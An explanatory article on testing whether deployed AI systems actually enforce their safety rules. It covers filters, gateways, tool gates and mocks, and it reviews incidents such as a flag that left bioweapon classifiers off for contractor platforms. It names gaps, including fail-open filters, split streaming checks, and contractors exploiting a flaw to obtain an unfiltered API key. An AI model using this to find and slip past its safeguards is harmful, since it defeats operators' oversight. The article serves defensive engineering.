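# End-to-end testing of safety enforcement in deployed AI systems

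## What lies between a written rule and its enforcement?

A deployed AI system is a model together with the software through which people use it. Its operator sets rules that limit what the model may write and what it may do through other software, such as send an email or pay out money. End-to-end testing of safety enforcement means sending real requests to the running system and checking whether those rules take effect. Most of its vocabulary comes from software testing and computer security.

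Policy logic is the code or model that decides whether to allow a request, an action or an answer. Enforcement is that decision taking effect in the running system, so that whatever it forbids does not happen. An operator can have flawless policy logic and no enforcement, for example if nobody connected the policy logic to the system that pays out money.

A hypothetical online shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The shop has two rules for it: a human must approve any refund above $200, and replies must never contain a card number. The refund rule governs an action and the card rule governs text, so the shop has to enforce them in different places.

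### The path of one request

A customer opens the chat window on a shop's website, writes that a $250 coffee machine arrived broken, pastes in a card number and asks for a refund. The chat window is one surface, or way into the system. The phone app and the support staff's internal tool are others. Requests from different surfaces may pass through different parts of the system. The production stack is all the software, configuration and hardware that a real request passes through.

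The request first reaches a load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines. Kubernetes is a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines. Its developers' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025) explains that balancing traffic is harder for language models than for web pages because model sessions often run long and keep data in one server's memory, so assigning requests to servers in turn works badly. The extension instead checks each server's queue and memory use before picking one. The developers' own benchmark put ten copies of a model behind a single entrance. In such a setup, two identical messages sent a second apart may well reach different machines.

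The gateway comes next, and it typically checks who is calling and which model they want. (In the Kubernetes design, the gateway and the load balancer are one piece of software; elsewhere they are separate.) Kubernetes' *Gateway API Inference Extension* documentation also describes gradual rollouts, in which the operator splits traffic between an old and a new version of a model, so customers do not all use the same system. This layer can also turn requests away when every server is overloaded. *Deep Dive into the Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), published by CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, lists this "load shedding" among the extension's purposes. A customer may not be able to tell such a refusal from one based on the shop's rules.

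The input filter then checks the customer's message. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents (systems in which a model chooses its own actions), describes two ways to run this check. The model can start after the check finishes, or both can start together, which is faster but means the model may already be running when the filter flags the message. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* describes filters that mask the sensitive part of a message and let the rest through instead of rejecting the whole message.

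The message now reaches the model server, the machine that runs the model. A model instructed to hold large refunds will often hold them, but the instruction doesn't guarantee it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, advises developers in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to put authorization in the systems that carry out the action rather than leave it to the model. Suppose the model answers with a tool call (a request that software act for it), asking for a $250 refund on order A17.

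The tool runtime receives that call and carries it out. This is the best place to stop a refund, because the exact amount is known and the money has not moved. In OpenAI's toolkit, when the model calls a tool that needs approval, the run pauses and records the pending call. The application approves or rejects the call, and the run resumes from its saved state. Developers can also check a tool's result after the tool runs, which helps enforce the card rule. If the payment service returns the customer's card details and the runtime removes them, the model can't copy the number from that result.

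Last, the output filter checks the finished reply before the customer receives it, and the log records what happened. OWASP lists logging among the measures that limit damage without preventing it.

| Part | Can it stop the $250 refund? | Can it stop a card number in the reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancer | Only by turning the whole request away | Only by turning the whole request away |
| Gateway | Only by turning the whole request away | Only by turning the whole request away |
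| Input filter | Only by guessing from the message what the model will do | Partly: it can mask a number that the customer typed |
| Model server | The model may decline, but nothing compels it | The model may leave the number out, but nothing compels it |
| Tool runtime | Yes | Partly: it can strip the number from a tool's result |
| Output filter | No, the money has gone | Yes |
| Log | No | No |

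### Deciding and enforcing

Before any of these parts can apply a rule, someone has to turn an English sentence into code. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, warns that policies in natural language may be ambiguous and hard to encode. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which teaches Amazon's language for authorization rules, contains a small example. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it rejects a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless because it errs towards refusal, but it occurs in a teaching example with only two requirements.

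Hu and colleagues distinguish between a policy decision point, which determines whether to allow or deny a request, and a policy enforcement point, which stands between the requester and the protected resource and carries out the decision. The two may sit in different programs on different machines, and the decision point may fetch the facts it needs from yet another system. If the shop moved its refund rule to a central decision service, the tool runtime would have to query that service about every refund, send it the right amount, and act on the answer. The service would also need an up-to-date record of who had approved what.

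Amazon's AgentCore service lets operators evaluate policies without enforcing them. It places a policy engine at a gateway between an agent and its tools, and AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* defines two modes for the engine. In ENFORCE mode, the engine blocks calls that the policies deny. In LOG_ONLY mode, it evaluates every call and logs the decision but blocks nothing. AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY, which is sensible because a badly written rule could otherwise turn away honest customers. But if a shop forgot to switch to ENFORCE, its agent would still pay out refunds that the policies denied, even though the policy logic and the logged denials were correct.

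Even a perfect enforcement point doesn't help if money can be paid out through a route that bypasses it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder named the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. They meant this to hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they were wary of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. They also argued for refusing by default because it makes bugs easier to notice, which matters for testing. A bug in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause refusals, which somebody soon notices, but a bug in one that forbids things tends to let them through, and normal use may never reveal it. The shop's refund rule works by forbidding, since the runtime pays unless a condition stops it, whereas AWS's engine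 in ENFORCE mode denies any tool call that no policy permits.

Engineers can treat complete mediation as something to verify. For the Linux kernel, according to *Complete Mediation*, a section of a USENIX paper, this means showing that every controlled operation passes through some authorization check. OWASP applies the principle to AI applications, asking developers to validate every request that a model's tools make to other systems. This advice addresses excessive agency, a flaw that rose from sixth place in OWASP's 2025 list to third in OWASP (2026), the first edition to weigh a large body of real incident data alongside the community's ranking.

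Complete mediation is hard to achieve in agent software. OpenAI warns in its guide that input filters run only for the first agent in a chain, output filters only for the agent that writes the final answer, and tool checks only on the tools that a developer has attached them to. If the shop's assistant passed refunds to a second, specialist agent, the input filter would not run again. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that takes the consequential action.

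To estimate how much the usual controls miss, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight designs for placing controls, ranging from no control to a check inside the operating system's kernel. By their analysis, every design short of the kernel check misses five of the routes, including jobs the agent hands to a scheduler for later and background processes that outlive the call that started them. Their test workload exercised only four of the 15 routes, so much of this rests on reasoning about the designs rather than on measurement. The general point hardly depends on measurement, though, because a control can check only the actions that pass through it.

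### Testing the refund rule

The shop's engineers will want to test their refund rule, and they will probably begin with something like this, in the programming language Python:

```python
def run_refund(call, approvals, payments):
    if call.amount_usd > 200 and not approvals.has(call.order_id):
        return "held for approval"
    payments.refund(call.order_id, call.amount_usd)
    return "refunded"

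def test_large_refund_waits():
    call = ToolCall(order_id="A17", amount_usd=250)
    approvals = Mock()
    approvals.has.return_value = False
    payments = Mock()

    assert run_refund(call, approvals, payments) == "held for approval"
    payments.refund.assert_not_called()
```

The first function implements the rule. The second passes it a $250 refund that nobody has approved, then checks that the first function holds the refund and never contacts the payment service. This is a unit test, which tests one component alone and uses stand-ins for everything around it. A mock is a stand-in that returns answers the test's author wrote.

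The test uses mocks for the payment service and the approval queue, and the mock queue always denies the request. Instead of running the model, the test uses a tool call that an engineer wrote by hand, with the amount in dollars and the field names that the function expects. It leaves out the surface, the load balancer, the gateway, both filters, the log, and the configuration that is supposed to connect `run_refund` to the live assistant.

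There are practical reasons to mock the model in tests. *Testing AI features*, the internal guidance of GitLab, a large software development platform, tells engineers to "always mock third-party AI provider calls" in unit tests, because mocks keep the tests fast and reliable. GitLab's integration and user interface tests also mock the provider. The guidance reserves real model responses for a small number of end-to-end tests, since these are slow and a provider may be down. It suggests that these tests check fixed details, such as the chatbot's name, rather than the generated text. A few of them run continuously against the live system and against staging, a rehearsal copy of it.

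The tests that GitLab calls end-to-end run an agent through a real software pipeline, but some still take the model's replies from a script. A team that follows GitLab's guidance will run most of its tests without a model. A stray "<" in the test data makes the mock model return placeholder text without raising an error.

O'Reilly's *Unit Testing*, a chapter of a book on software engineering at Google, points out that small tests run quickly, give the same result each time and make failures easy to trace, so developers run them constantly. *Larger Testing*, from the same book, warns that a mock may not behave like the thing it replaces. The book also notes that hand-written test data cover a narrow range of cases and tend to reflect the author's biases. Google's *Test Doubles* concludes that unit tests with stand-ins often need larger tests beside them.

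There are two main kinds of larger test. An integration test joins two or more real components, such as the refund function and the real approval queue. An end-to-end test starts at the user interface and checks the final effect of the whole stack. For the shop, that means typing the complaint into the chat window, then checking whether $250 has left the payment account. A single test request to a live deployment is called a probe. Google's *Testing for Reliability* makes a related distinction between traditional tests, which developers run offline, and production tests, which run against a live service.

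A test can be live without being end-to-end. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* builds nearly the same system as the shop's, a refund tool with a $1,000 limit, and sends the running gateway a $500 request, which should go through, and a $2,000 request, which should not. These requests would expose an engine left in LOG_ONLY mode, and the tutorial's troubleshooting list includes an entry for "Policy not enforced". But they go straight to the gateway as ready-made tool calls, with no customer typing anything and no model choosing an amount. The tutorial also switches off the check on who is calling, for simplicity, and tells readers to turn it on in production. By the definitions above, this is an integration test on live components, and it could not reveal that an assistant had another route to the payment service.

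A passing test is evidence that the live system enforces a rule only to the extent that the test would have failed if enforcement were missing. The shop's unit test would fail if someone changed 200 to 2,000, and it is better than any probe for catching mistakes like that because it takes milliseconds and moves no money. But it would still pass if the deployed runtime never called `run_refund`, or if the support staff's tool paid refunds directly. How far the shop should rely on the test depends on which of these faults real systems have, and how often.

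## Why can a rule that passes its unit tests fail in production?

The shop's unit test calls the check, passes it an accurate description of the refund and waits for the result. These steps might not happen when `run_refund` runs in production. For the rule to work there, the system has to call the check, pass it the same data the refund will use, wait for the result and follow it, block the refund if no result arrives, behave the same way on every server, and leave no other way to pay out the money. Any of these six conditions can fail even when the policy logic is correct.

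Vendor documentation describes many of these faults, often as settings a customer might choose for good reasons. It shows how a fault can arise, but not how many deployments have it.

### The system never calls the check

Suppose the shop attaches its output filter to the website's chat window. A year later, another team builds the phone app, connects it to the model server through a new address, and forgets to add the filter. The filter's unit tests still pass because the filter itself works, but the app's users receive unfiltered output.

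Envoy is an open-source program that forwards network traffic and can first check each request with a separate authorization service. Envoy's *External Authorization* explains how to turn this check off for particular URL paths, and a sample configuration does so for everything under `/static`. That is reasonable for logos and style sheets, which anyone may see. But if someone later put a page of order data under `/static`, Envoy would serve it without the check. Envoy counts the requests it lets through because the check is off, so an operator who looks at the counter can notice them.

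A default setting can leave the same gap. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy* describes a connector between Kong's gateway software and Amazon's content filters. By default, the connector checks only what the customer sends, but the shop's card rule applies to the assistant's replies. A team that installed the connector with its default settings would have a working filter that never checks those replies.

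Microsoft's Foundry platform lets developers attach a guardrail, which is a named set of checks, to a model or an agent. An agent's own guardrail entirely replaces the model's. If a developer adds a check for personal information to the model, then gives the agent a guardrail without one, the agent runs without that check. Tool calls go unscanned unless the agent's guardrail explicitly covers them. Two checks still in preview have no effect on agents, although they work on a model with the same guardrail. A team that tested the model directly could therefore wrongly conclude that the same checks protect the agent.

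An upgrade can also disconnect a check that used to run. Kubernetes lets operators register admission webhooks, outside programs that it consults before creating or changing things in a cluster of machines. The shop could use one to refuse any model server that lacks an output filter. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, a webhook registered for one version of the interface can by default catch requests made through another, as long as Kubernetes still serves both. Once Kubernetes removes the old version, a webhook registered only for that version stops intercepting requests made through the new one.

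### The check sees different data from what takes effect

Chat assistants usually stream their replies, so the customer sees the first words while the model is still generating the rest. The output filter then has to check the reply in pieces. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks on an agent's reply. Kong's connector collects a set number of tokens (words or fragments of words) before each check.

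If a filter checked every 50 characters separately, it could miss a card number that began in one piece and ended in the next. A 16-digit number written without spaces would be split this way from 15 of the 50 possible starting positions, or 30% of the time. A unit test that gives the filter a whole reply can't reveal the fault, and one live probe with the number at a random position would miss it 70% of the time. A product may avoid the fault by checking each new piece together with some earlier text, and the shop can test whether it does by streaming a dummy number through it at various positions.

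A check may also receive too little context. Databricks, a data platform company, offers guardrails in which a second language model, the evaluator, judges each message. According to Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the evaluator receives only the text of that message, without earlier turns, tool calls, images or the main model's instructions. If a customer describes a $250 refund, the assistant asks whether to go ahead, and the customer answers "yes please", an evaluator checking that answer for large refund requests would receive only "yes please". Databricks limits the input to keep the evaluator fast, and it warns that the evaluator will miss patterns that span several messages.

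Envoy can send part of a request's body to the authorization service. One of its sample configurations sends at most 1,024 bytes and allows the message to be incomplete. If a shop copied those settings and a customer wrote a long complaint before the refund amount, the amount might not reach the authorization service.

A rule can fail in production because the data change after the check. In Kubernetes, a later webhook can modify an object that an earlier one has already examined, so the documentation recommends doing final checks with a type of webhook that runs after all modifications. Envoy's documentation warns of a similar problem with routes. Envoy selects the rules for a request based on the route it matches, but a later step can make Envoy select the route again. The request may then reach a destination whose authorization rules Envoy never applied.

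The shop's code has this kind of weakness because `run_refund` looks up approvals by order number alone. If a human approved a $250 refund on order A17 last week and the approval is still on file, the function would accept it today for a $900 refund on the same order.

### The verdict comes too late, or nobody acts on it

Holding text back until a filter has checked it makes the assistant feel slower, so vendors offer a faster mode. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes both options for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In the default synchronous mode, Bedrock scans each piece of the reply before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends each piece at once and scans in the background, blocking later pieces if it finds something forbidden. Asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, so it is the wrong choice for the shop's card rule.

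Microsoft offers the same choice. Microsoft's *Content filtering* guarantees that its asynchronous filter will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. A card number has 16 digits, so the customer could read all of it before the signal arrives. Microsoft recommends that the application then redact what it has already shown. Part of the enforcement therefore happens in the shop's chat window, in code that a different team may have written. The filter can classify the text correctly in both modes, so a unit test of the filter would pass in both.

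A rule's verdict can also arrive on time but have no effect. Databricks's Log mode and the LOG_ONLY mode of AWS's policy engine both record the verdict without enforcing it. On Foundry, a developer can set a model's checks to annotate content without blocking it, which leaves the application to read the annotation and act on it.

### The check breaks and the request goes through

A filter is a service that can fail. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, offers a product called AI Security for Apps that detects unsafe topics. According to Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026), the company was investigating intermittent failures in that detection at 16:31 UTC on 27 October 2026 and was working on a fix three minutes later. Those first notices don't give a cause or indicate whether messages went through unchecked. Testers can miss intermittent failures because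 a probe may arrive while the filter is working.

When a check breaks, the system can either let the request through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter for Azure OpenAI that fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering and returns HTTP code 200, the ordinary code for success. The only sign is an error object in the response with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for. If the shop's application doesn't check for it, a customer could receive a card number during an outage, and the shop's records might show a normal conversation.

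| Check | Time limit | What happens if the check fails or runs out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI content filter | Not given | The request completes unfiltered |
| Databricks' guardrails in Enforce mode (a beta feature) | 15 seconds per attempt, up to two attempts | The gateway refuses the request |
| Databricks' guardrails in Log mode | The same | The request goes through silently |
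| Envoy's external authorization | 200 milliseconds by default | Envoy refuses the request, unless the operator has set `failure_mode_allow` to true |
| Kubernetes' admission webhooks | 10 seconds by default | Kubernetes refuses the request, unless `failurePolicy` is `Ignore` |

The Envoy default comes from an earlier version of Envoy's documentation. AWS's guide to streaming does not cover outages, so a Bedrock customer would have to determine the behaviour during an outage some other way.

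Products built on a platform may not keep its safe defaults. KEDA is an add-on that adjusts how many copies of a program Kubernetes runs. According to its *Admission Webhooks* documentation for version 2.13, KEDA registers its webhooks with `Ignore`, the opposite of the Kubernetes default, so users who always want the check must change the setting.

Lost permissions can disable a check as completely as an outage. On Databricks, a customer's own evaluator runs with the access rights of the person who owns it. If that person changes jobs and loses access to the underlying model, every guardrail call fails. In Enforce mode, the shop's assistant would then stop working and someone would notice within minutes, but in Log mode the guardrail would just stop producing verdicts.

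Failing open can be reasonable. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) built small programs called gates that check an agent's tool calls before they run. If a gate crashes, their system records the error and lets the call proceed, because they didn't want bugs in the gates to block legitimate work. That seems fine for a research prototype. For the shop's refund rule, failing closed looks better, because money paid out wrongly may be hard to recover, while waiting an hour for a refund does a customer little harm.

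A service that consults a language model may well take longer than Envoy's 200-millisecond time limit, and with the default settings Envoy would then refuse honest customers. An engineer under pressure could stop these refusals by raising the limit or by setting `failure_mode_allow` to true, but the second change disables the rule whenever the service exceeds the limit.

### Servers run different versions or settings

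Say a shop lowers the largest refund it allows without approval from $500 to $200, but one of its ten servers misses the update. About a tenth of customers can still get a $300 refund without approval. An engineer who tries one $300 refund after the change has a 90% chance of seeing the new rule work.

Differences between testing and production can be brief and harmless. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to connecting Amazon's filters to a gateway called AISIX, warns that new settings take time to reach the gateway, so the first request may not reflect them. The guide therefore has the reader check the live gateway with two real requests, one innocent and one containing a word the filter should block.

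Other differences are deliberate. In a canary release, an operator applies a change to a small share of traffic before rolling it out to everyone. Envoy has a setting for the fraction of requests on which its authorization check runs, so operators can introduce a new rule cautiously. If the team left this setting at 50%, half of all requests on every server would go unchecked.

In Kubernetes, a check can be missing from some of the machines that need it. An operator can tell Kubernetes to look for a webhook, which performs the check, on the same machine as the server that calls it. According to the documentation, this is risky unless the operator runs the webhook on every machine that might call it. If one machine lacks the webhook, the failure policy determines whether that machine refuses or admits all the requests the webhook was meant to check.

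The model that applies a rule can change even when the settings stay the same. Databricks suggests giving an evaluator a backup model, which takes over when the first one returns an error or is overloaded. This keeps the guardrail available, but the backup may judge the same content differently. A team that tests when traffic is light will probably test only the first model.

### The action takes another route

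The shop might guard its refund tool perfectly and forget that its assistant can also cancel orders. If cancelling a $900 order automatically returns the customer's money, the assistant can pay out $900 without calling the refund tool.

Whether such a route matters depends on what the tool at the end of it will accept. Reddy and colleagues studied this in the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. With gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, 78% of the failures left the airline's database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. Adding four gates in front of the tools raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gates added little in the benchmark's retail part, where the tools check their own preconditions.

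The 78% comes from a benchmark chosen for its permissive tools, so it isn't an estimate for real companies. The comparison with retail is more useful. A payment service that itself refuses any unapproved payment above $200 protects the shop against the cancellation route, the support staff's tool and routes nobody has thought of, while a check in front of one tool protects only that tool. Toyoda and colleagues' list of 15 routes suggests that an agent with broad access to a computer has many ways to act, and that it's hard to be sure of having found them all.

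### Why a mock hides these faults

The shop's unit test replaces the approval queue with a mock that immediately answers "no". The test checks only how `run_refund` handles that answer, so it can pass even if the real queue doesn't exist, is unreachable, answers too late, or returns something other than a plain yes or no.

Suppose another team has written the real queue like this:

```python
class ApprovalQueue:
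    async def has(self, order_id):
        return await self.database.lookup(order_id)
```

Because `has` is `async`, calling it returns a placeholder for an answer that will come later. `run_refund` never awaits the answer, and Python treats the placeholder as true, so the function pays every refund, whatever its size, as though someone had approved it. The unit test still passes because the mock returns an ordinary `False`.

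Better mocks would help. Python can generate a mock from the definition of the real class, and a test that uses it would catch this error. An engineer who has read Microsoft's documentation can write a mock filter that returns the "not filtered" error, then check that the application withholds the reply. Another mock can imitate a queue that never responds. These tests take little effort to write, and the shop should have them. But each one covers a failure that somebody has already imagined, and it works only if the engineer has described that failure correctly.

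No mock can reveal a surface that never calls `run_refund`, a server with an old copy of it, or a cancellation that also pays out money. Reading the configuration or automatically comparing all the servers' settings might reveal these faults without a live request, if someone knows where to look.

### What verified policies leave unproved

Unit tests try only a few inputs, so software engineers sometimes also check policy logic with proofs, which can cover all inputs. The Cedar language, for example, has an analyzer that looks for conflicting policies and vacuous ones, which have no effect. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes how other researchers used it to check policies that a language model had translated from written instructions.

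NOMOS is a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for tool calls, and its checks are simpler than proofs. A language model reads each clause and proposes rules in five separate runs. An ordinary program then discards or repairs proposals that cannot work, and a majority vote across the runs decides which of the rest to keep. The finished rules go into a gate that allows or blocks each tool call in microseconds without consulting a model.

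The program mechanically checks whether the tool in each proposed rule exists, whether it accepts the argument that the rule reads, and whether the rule could block the tool that would satisfy it. In τ²-bench's retail policy, for instance, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. The program repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed rules for the airline and 13% for the retailer.

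In the benchmark, the compiled rules reduced the share of the agent's state-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. They would also close the gap with order A17, because they require a new confirmation for each attempt.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not show that a rule means what its clause means. Given an instruction to make sure that a phone bill is overdue before requesting payment, the compiler produced a well-formed rule with the opposite effect, which prohibited requesting payment while a bill is overdue. The researchers found the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded. The checks also do not detect a clause that the compiler has missed, which then goes unenforced. For the retailer, the compiled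 rules caught 153 of the 190 calls that a hand-written set of rules would have refused.

A correctly written rule can still fail if it doesn't receive the inputs it needs. In NOMOS, when a fact is missing, a rule that forbids something lets the call through, while a rule that requires something blocks it, so the compiler favors requirements for approvals. A missing input caused failures in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in an agent's data to redirect the agent. In the workplace chat tests, a rule meant to stop messages to unknown recipients read an argument called `recipient`, which some of the tools didn't have. The rule never applied to those tools, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 cases. An extra check on argument names reduced that to zero, but the repaired rule was much broader, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

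The gate also relies on the structured records that tools return. If the shop's order system returned the wrong price for a coffee machine, even a correct rule about prices would produce the wrong decision. *Envoy ext_authz*, from the authorization software company Cerbos, describes the same dependence in more conventional systems, where the interface for authorization decisions relies on the caller to supply the facts, and each team connecting a system to it has to work out how to get them.

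Even a proof that the shop's policy engine holds every unapproved refund above $200 would assume that the engine receives the correct amount and the correct state of the approval queue. It would not show that the tool runtime calls the engine before every payment or enforces its decision.

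## What have failures in deployed AI systems shown?

Vendors' documentation shows how enforcement can fail, and incident reports can show actual failures, how long they lasted, and who noticed them. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to assess whether a test could have caught them. Two are imperfect examples because one made answers worse without affecting any safety rule, and the other happened in a test environment rather than a product.

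### Faults on some servers but not others

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and offers them through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds. It wants users to get equally good answers whichever chip handles the request. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that kept it from meeting this goal in August and September 2025. None of them disabled a safety rule, but a safety filter could be missing from some servers in the same way. Anthropic also published unusually exact figures on how the faults spread.

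On 5 August, the routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made an unrelated, routine change to load balancing that increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests is therefore a poor guide to the share of people affected. If those servers had lacked a safety filter, some users would have had whole conversations without one, while most would have noticed nothing.

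Because routing is sticky, twenty probes in one conversation would mostly reach the same server and reveal little more than one probe would. In early August, a new conversation had less than a 1-in-100 chance of starting on a wrong server, so a tester would have needed hundreds of separate conversations to be fairly sure of finding the error.

Which platform a team tested mattered even more. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, so a team that tested only there would almost certainly have missed the problem. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but its rollout on Bedrock was not complete until 18 September.

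The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so the answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third fault came from a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic deployed new code for choosing each token on 25 or 26 August (its account gives both dates). This exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The code gave correct results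 on ordinary processors, so a unit test on an engineer's laptop would probably have passed.

A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had been hiding this bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because it believed it had fixed the cause of that problem. An end-to-end test in July would have passed, since the workaround still compensated for the bug. Safety checks can hide each other's faults in the same way. A shop's input filter could be broken for months while its output filter caught everything, and a test that checked only the final reply would miss this until somebody relaxed the output filter.

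Users noticed the faults before Anthropic's tests detected them. Complaints began in early August, but they were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It had been running benchmarks and safety evaluations and releasing changes to small canary groups first, but the evaluations missed the faults because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

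Different kinds of tests might have caught these faults. Anthropic fixed the routing error by correcting the routing logic, so a unit test with the right example might have been enough. The misconfiguration existed only on the deployed servers, and Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Engineers eventually reproduced the compiler bug in a small program, so catching it didn't require an end-to-end test, but the program had to run on a TPU. Anthropic also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Those would have helped most with the routing error, which grew because of a change in how live traffic flowed.

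Safety rules are easier to test than quality in one respect. Detecting a slight decline in answer quality takes statistics, while a test can check directly whether $250 has left the shop's account. But customers complain about quality faults, and they might never have complained about a safety filter missing from 0.8% of requests.

### A flag that disabled a filter and its log

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, to block requests for help with biological weapons. These classifiers are part of a four-layer plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes on the page about its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The layers are, in order, controls on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a process for detecting and fixing jailbreaks (tricks that get around safeguards).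 Each layer was supposed to catch what the previous one missed.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed in August 2026 that a single flag had removed the real-time classifiers for eleven months from the platforms where contractors talk to Claude models and rate the answers, which left the later safety layers with no flagged messages to examine. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA* notes that many of those vendors could not have screened out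 even a low-level malicious actor.

Anthropic had meant the flag only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of what the classifiers would have flagged. AWS's LOG_ONLY mode at least records the calls that it should have stopped. This flag left an empty record, which is also what an operator would expect to find if all the contractors had behaved well.

Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message that people had sent during the period. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

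The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. One reason, given in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), is that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction, not a few exchanges. That seems plausible, and most of the conversations were short. But staff read few, if any, transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, so the reassurance depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

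According to Clubic, Anthropic discovered the problem itself, after publishing its previous risk report in February 2026. That report did not cover the feedback platforms, and Anthropic has since revised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low. All these figures come from the company. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, gained the power to request an external review of such reports, but thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used it. METR, an outside evaluator, did examine the February report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers only the part about AI systems doing AI research.

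The classifiers worked correctly, so a unit test of them would have passed throughout. A unit test of the flag might have passed too. If the flag was meant to exempt internal testers, then turning off blocking was correct, and the mistake was applying the flag to 50,000 contractors. One end-to-end test could have exposed the gap, since the fault affected all traffic on these platforms. A tester would have logged in as a contractor, sent a message that should be blocked, and checked whether it was.

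A tester could not have taken a refusal as proof that the classifiers were running, because a Claude model may refuse to help with a weapon without any classifier. Checking for the classifier's own verdict would have been more reliable. Someone would also have had to think of testing the feedback platforms, which seems unlikely because the company's risk assessment had just overlooked them.

*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from outside the company, recommends regularly testing each filter with known violations, treating any miss as a sign that the filter has broken, and continuing to log when blocking is off. Logging might have helped even more than the tests, because red-teamers were already sending harmful messages through these platforms. An engineer who compared those messages with the classifiers' log would have seen that hundreds of expected verdicts were all missing.

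The discovery led Anthropic to think it more likely that it had similar problems it did not know about. Its report also disclosed several smaller problems. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. A bug also weakened a defense against copying Fable 5, another of its models, for a few days on one surface. Filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of the company's training data had no effect for several generations of models because they were misconfigured.

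### Confidential email in two folders

Organizations that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files, can label a message "Confidential" and set a policy to keep Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a blog post by someone who administers such a system, reports that in early 2026 Copilot Chat used labelled messages in its answers if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folder. The policy apparently still worked everywhere else.

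Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Nobody outside Microsoft knows when the problem began, and the blog's author wondered whether the policy had ever worked for those two folders. The number of affected organizations is unpublished, though Copilot had 15 million paid seats at the time.

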